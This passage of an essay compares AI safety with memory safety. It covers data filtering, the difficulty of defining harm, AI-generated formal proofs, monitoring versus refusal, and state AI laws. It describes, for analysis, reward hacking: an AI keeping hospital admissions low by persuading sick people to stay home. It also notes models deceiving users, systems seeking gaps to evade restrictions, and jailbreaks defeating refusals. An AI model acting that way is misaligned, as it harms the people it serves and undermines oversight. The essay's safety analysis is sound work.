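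Filtering has limits, though. The models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might find what its training left out. A more capable model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also doesn't prevent prompt injection or reward hacking, which don't depend on dangerous information. It removes one kind of harm about as thoroughly as Rust removes memory bugs, but it is less thorough in subjects like hacking.

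### Why harm is harder to define than memory safety

Memory safety can be defined in one sentence, as accessing memory only within an object's bounds and during its lifetime. Nobody has written a comparable definition of harm, and every proposal except data filtering relies on a system to recognize what people would object to. Even filtering requires someone to decide which texts are dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit the difficulty, giving the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

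Using a measurable proxy for harm is also risky. A health system might count hospital admissions as a sign of harm, since sick people go to hospital. An AI told to keep admissions low could succeed by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is the same problem as reward hacking, and a proof would not help, because the system would meet its specification.

Proponents reply that other approaches also have to formalise what an AI should aim for, so the difficulty is not peculiar to theirs. They expect AI to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two drafts give different answers so that people can choose. They also propose rules that are stricter than necessary, which would forbid some harmless actions but be easier to state.

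Their most convincing reply is that many useful rules don't mention harm. A machine that makes DNA could be built not to produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens. A computer could block every login without the right password, and an AI chip could stop working outside a permitted building. Engineers could try to prove each of these properties without defining harm.

The claim that every approach shares the problem is weaker, because safety training can use people's judgements about particular cases without a general definition. That is one reason developers use it. The narrow rules avoid the objection because they guarantee less. A DNA machine with a list of known pathogens doesn't stop someone from designing a new one, and a chip that works in only one building may still run a model that deceives its users there. The security kernels of the 1980s are also a warning, because their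 designers proved a property that turned out not to be quite what users wanted.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, the amount of work proofs required was an equally serious objection. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that they had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the proofs.

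The researchers began with existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing can try only a sample of inputs, so they turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then had to prove each statement, and the program Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proof.

The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could read all these lines, but a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes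 and the model tries again. People can therefore use a proof without reading it or trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they trust the much smaller checker.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

These proofs can make old C code memory-safe without translating it into Rust. Rust still has an advantage when programmers change the code, because its compiler rechecks it each time, whereas somebody may have to repair a proof.

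According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 ways of calling the libraries, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a single thread. It doesn't cover bugs elsewhere in the libraries or faults in real hardware. The comparison with seL4 also overstates Claude's result, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash.

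Other results suggest the same. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Zellic, the firm that audited Ubuntu's Rust tools, has helped verify a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but far more common. In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to write such a proof.

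Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. Fermat's theorem was easy to specify. Its proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The rule for the software libraries, that they shouldn't crash, was nearly as simple. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so the researchers could use the same rule for all 123 libraries without asking what each was for.

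Many bugs break rules specific to one program. The faulty `kill` command in Ubuntu's Rust tools, for example, ended other programs without itself crashing or misusing memory, so a proof that it never crashes would not have caught the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such bugs violate a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Before anyone can prove that a program has no such bugs, somebody has to write its implicit rules down.

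Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the world. They work for a company that sells such help, but the conclusion follows from the examples. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but he still isn't confident when he hears that a system has been verified, because verified systems can have bugs. An AI assistant has many more implicit rules than `kill`, and its developers can't list them all.

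### The case against relying on proofs

In an online discussion of what computer security can teach AI safety, a security specialist argued that real assurance needs formal proofs, and that such proofs are impossible because of the halting problem. This result from the 1930s shows that no program can correctly determine for all other programs whether they will eventually stop. The same limit applies to most questions about what programs do.

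Another participant replied that a checker doesn't need to answer every time. It can approve some programs, reject others and require changes when it can't decide, as Rust's compiler already does. The specialist accepted this, and they agreed that people could probably design systems to be checkable, though with great difficulty and only for properties that somebody can define formally, which brought them back to the specification problem.

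The second participant had a more practical doubt. In 2018, researchers discovered that programs could steal secrets by measuring tiny differences in a processor's timing. This participant then tried to work out how to prove software free of such leaks, and "got mostly nowhere". A proof covers only what people thought to include in its model, and an intelligent system trying to get round its restrictions would search for whatever they left out.

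### Barak on prevention and detection

Barak would put more effort into catching dangerous behaviour. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock. A model's refusal is like a lock, because someone determined to build a weapon will look for another way to get the answer. An investigation might stop them.

Detection also helps against repeated attempts. An attacker needs only one jailbreak to defeat a refusal, but has to avoid detection on every question. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each dangerous question, an attacker who needs 50 answers has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of getting them all unnoticed. As with layered defences, this estimate depends on independence, which may not hold because a disguise that hides one question may hide all of them.

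A false alarm harms the user less than a false refusal, because the user still gets an answer to a harmless request. Developers can therefore flag much more than they would block. But attackers are rare. If one user in a million is planning an attack and monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, investigators will have to examine about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. Barak acknowledges the conflict with privacy. His approach also fails for open-weight models, which people can run without monitoring, and for an agent that does irreversible damage before anyone reads the alert.

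Barak expects no single idea to solve AI safety. He thinks it will take many layers of defence and a lot of preparation, as computer security did. Finding software bugs, for instance, would be of little use if companies couldn't send out patches. On this view, AI safety will have no equivalent of Rust. But Rust didn't completely solve computer security either, and a design that removed one class of AI faults would still leave fewer for the other layers to catch.

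### How quickly a safer design could spread

Memory safety spread slowly because old code lasts for decades, but developers replace AI models much faster. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If somebody found a better way to train models, a developer could use it in the next generation and move every customer to the new model within months, without having to translate several billion lines of old code.

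Replacing a model can also introduce faults that the old one lacked, because the new model has been retrained, at least in part. The decay formula worked for Android because old code stayed in place while people removed its bugs. A line of models becomes safer over time only if its developers keep what they have learned about training, and it can become less safe if they move to harder tasks or faulty training environments. Open-weight models may not be replaced quickly, because people can keep using old copies for as long as they like.

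AI companies can adopt a new method within months. OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. But this method made models more capable, which gave companies a strong reason to copy it. A method that made models safer but less capable would spread more slowly and might not spread at all.

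Meanwhile, AI models keep improving. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. If the trend continued for a year, that figure would grow about tenfold, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

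Android's memory bugs fell by more than three-quarters in the five years after its developers began moving new code to safer languages. Five years is more than 16 doublings at METR's rate. The trend may not last that long, but even if it were much slower, a five-year transition would be far too slow to keep up. Barak makes a similar comparison with aviation, where the death rate took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold.

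The same trend suggests that if a safe design halved the length of task a model could complete, its developer would fall 3.6 months behind. That delay would be a small sacrifice for society in return for much safer AI. A company might not accept it, because its customers can switch to a competitor's model the same day. Governments or a few leading companies could remove that competitive pressure by agreeing to use the safer design together.

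At present they would have little to agree on. The longest stage by far in the history of memory safety was the 52 years between the first safe language and a substitute that C programmers would accept. AI developers are still in that stage, and fast replacement will help only after somebody has built something worth switching to. Guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and Russell's machines don't compete with today's general models, and filtering training text deals with too few faults to replace other safety work.

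AI might shorten the search for AI that is safe by design. Claude's proofs took weeks instead of years, and AI agents have already found fixes for several known failures in training. Barak doubts this will be enough, because he expects no pause between the arrival of AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful agents. Good methods can also be slow to replace bad ones. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed, had weaknesses, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

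### AI laws without a design to recommend

Governments can tell software companies what to do about memory bugs because a better design exists. American agencies recommend memory-safe languages by name, although companies don't have to follow the advice. The first state laws on advanced AI are binding on developers but don't specify a design.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

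Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further: from 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

A company's framework can describe a weak method, and an auditor who checks whether the company follows it won't necessarily check whether the method works. But a law that required today's safety training could hold back a better replacement. The Pentagon made a similarly early commitment when it required Ada before good compilers existed. Several years of incident reports in a common format could also begin to provide the missing count of AI failures.
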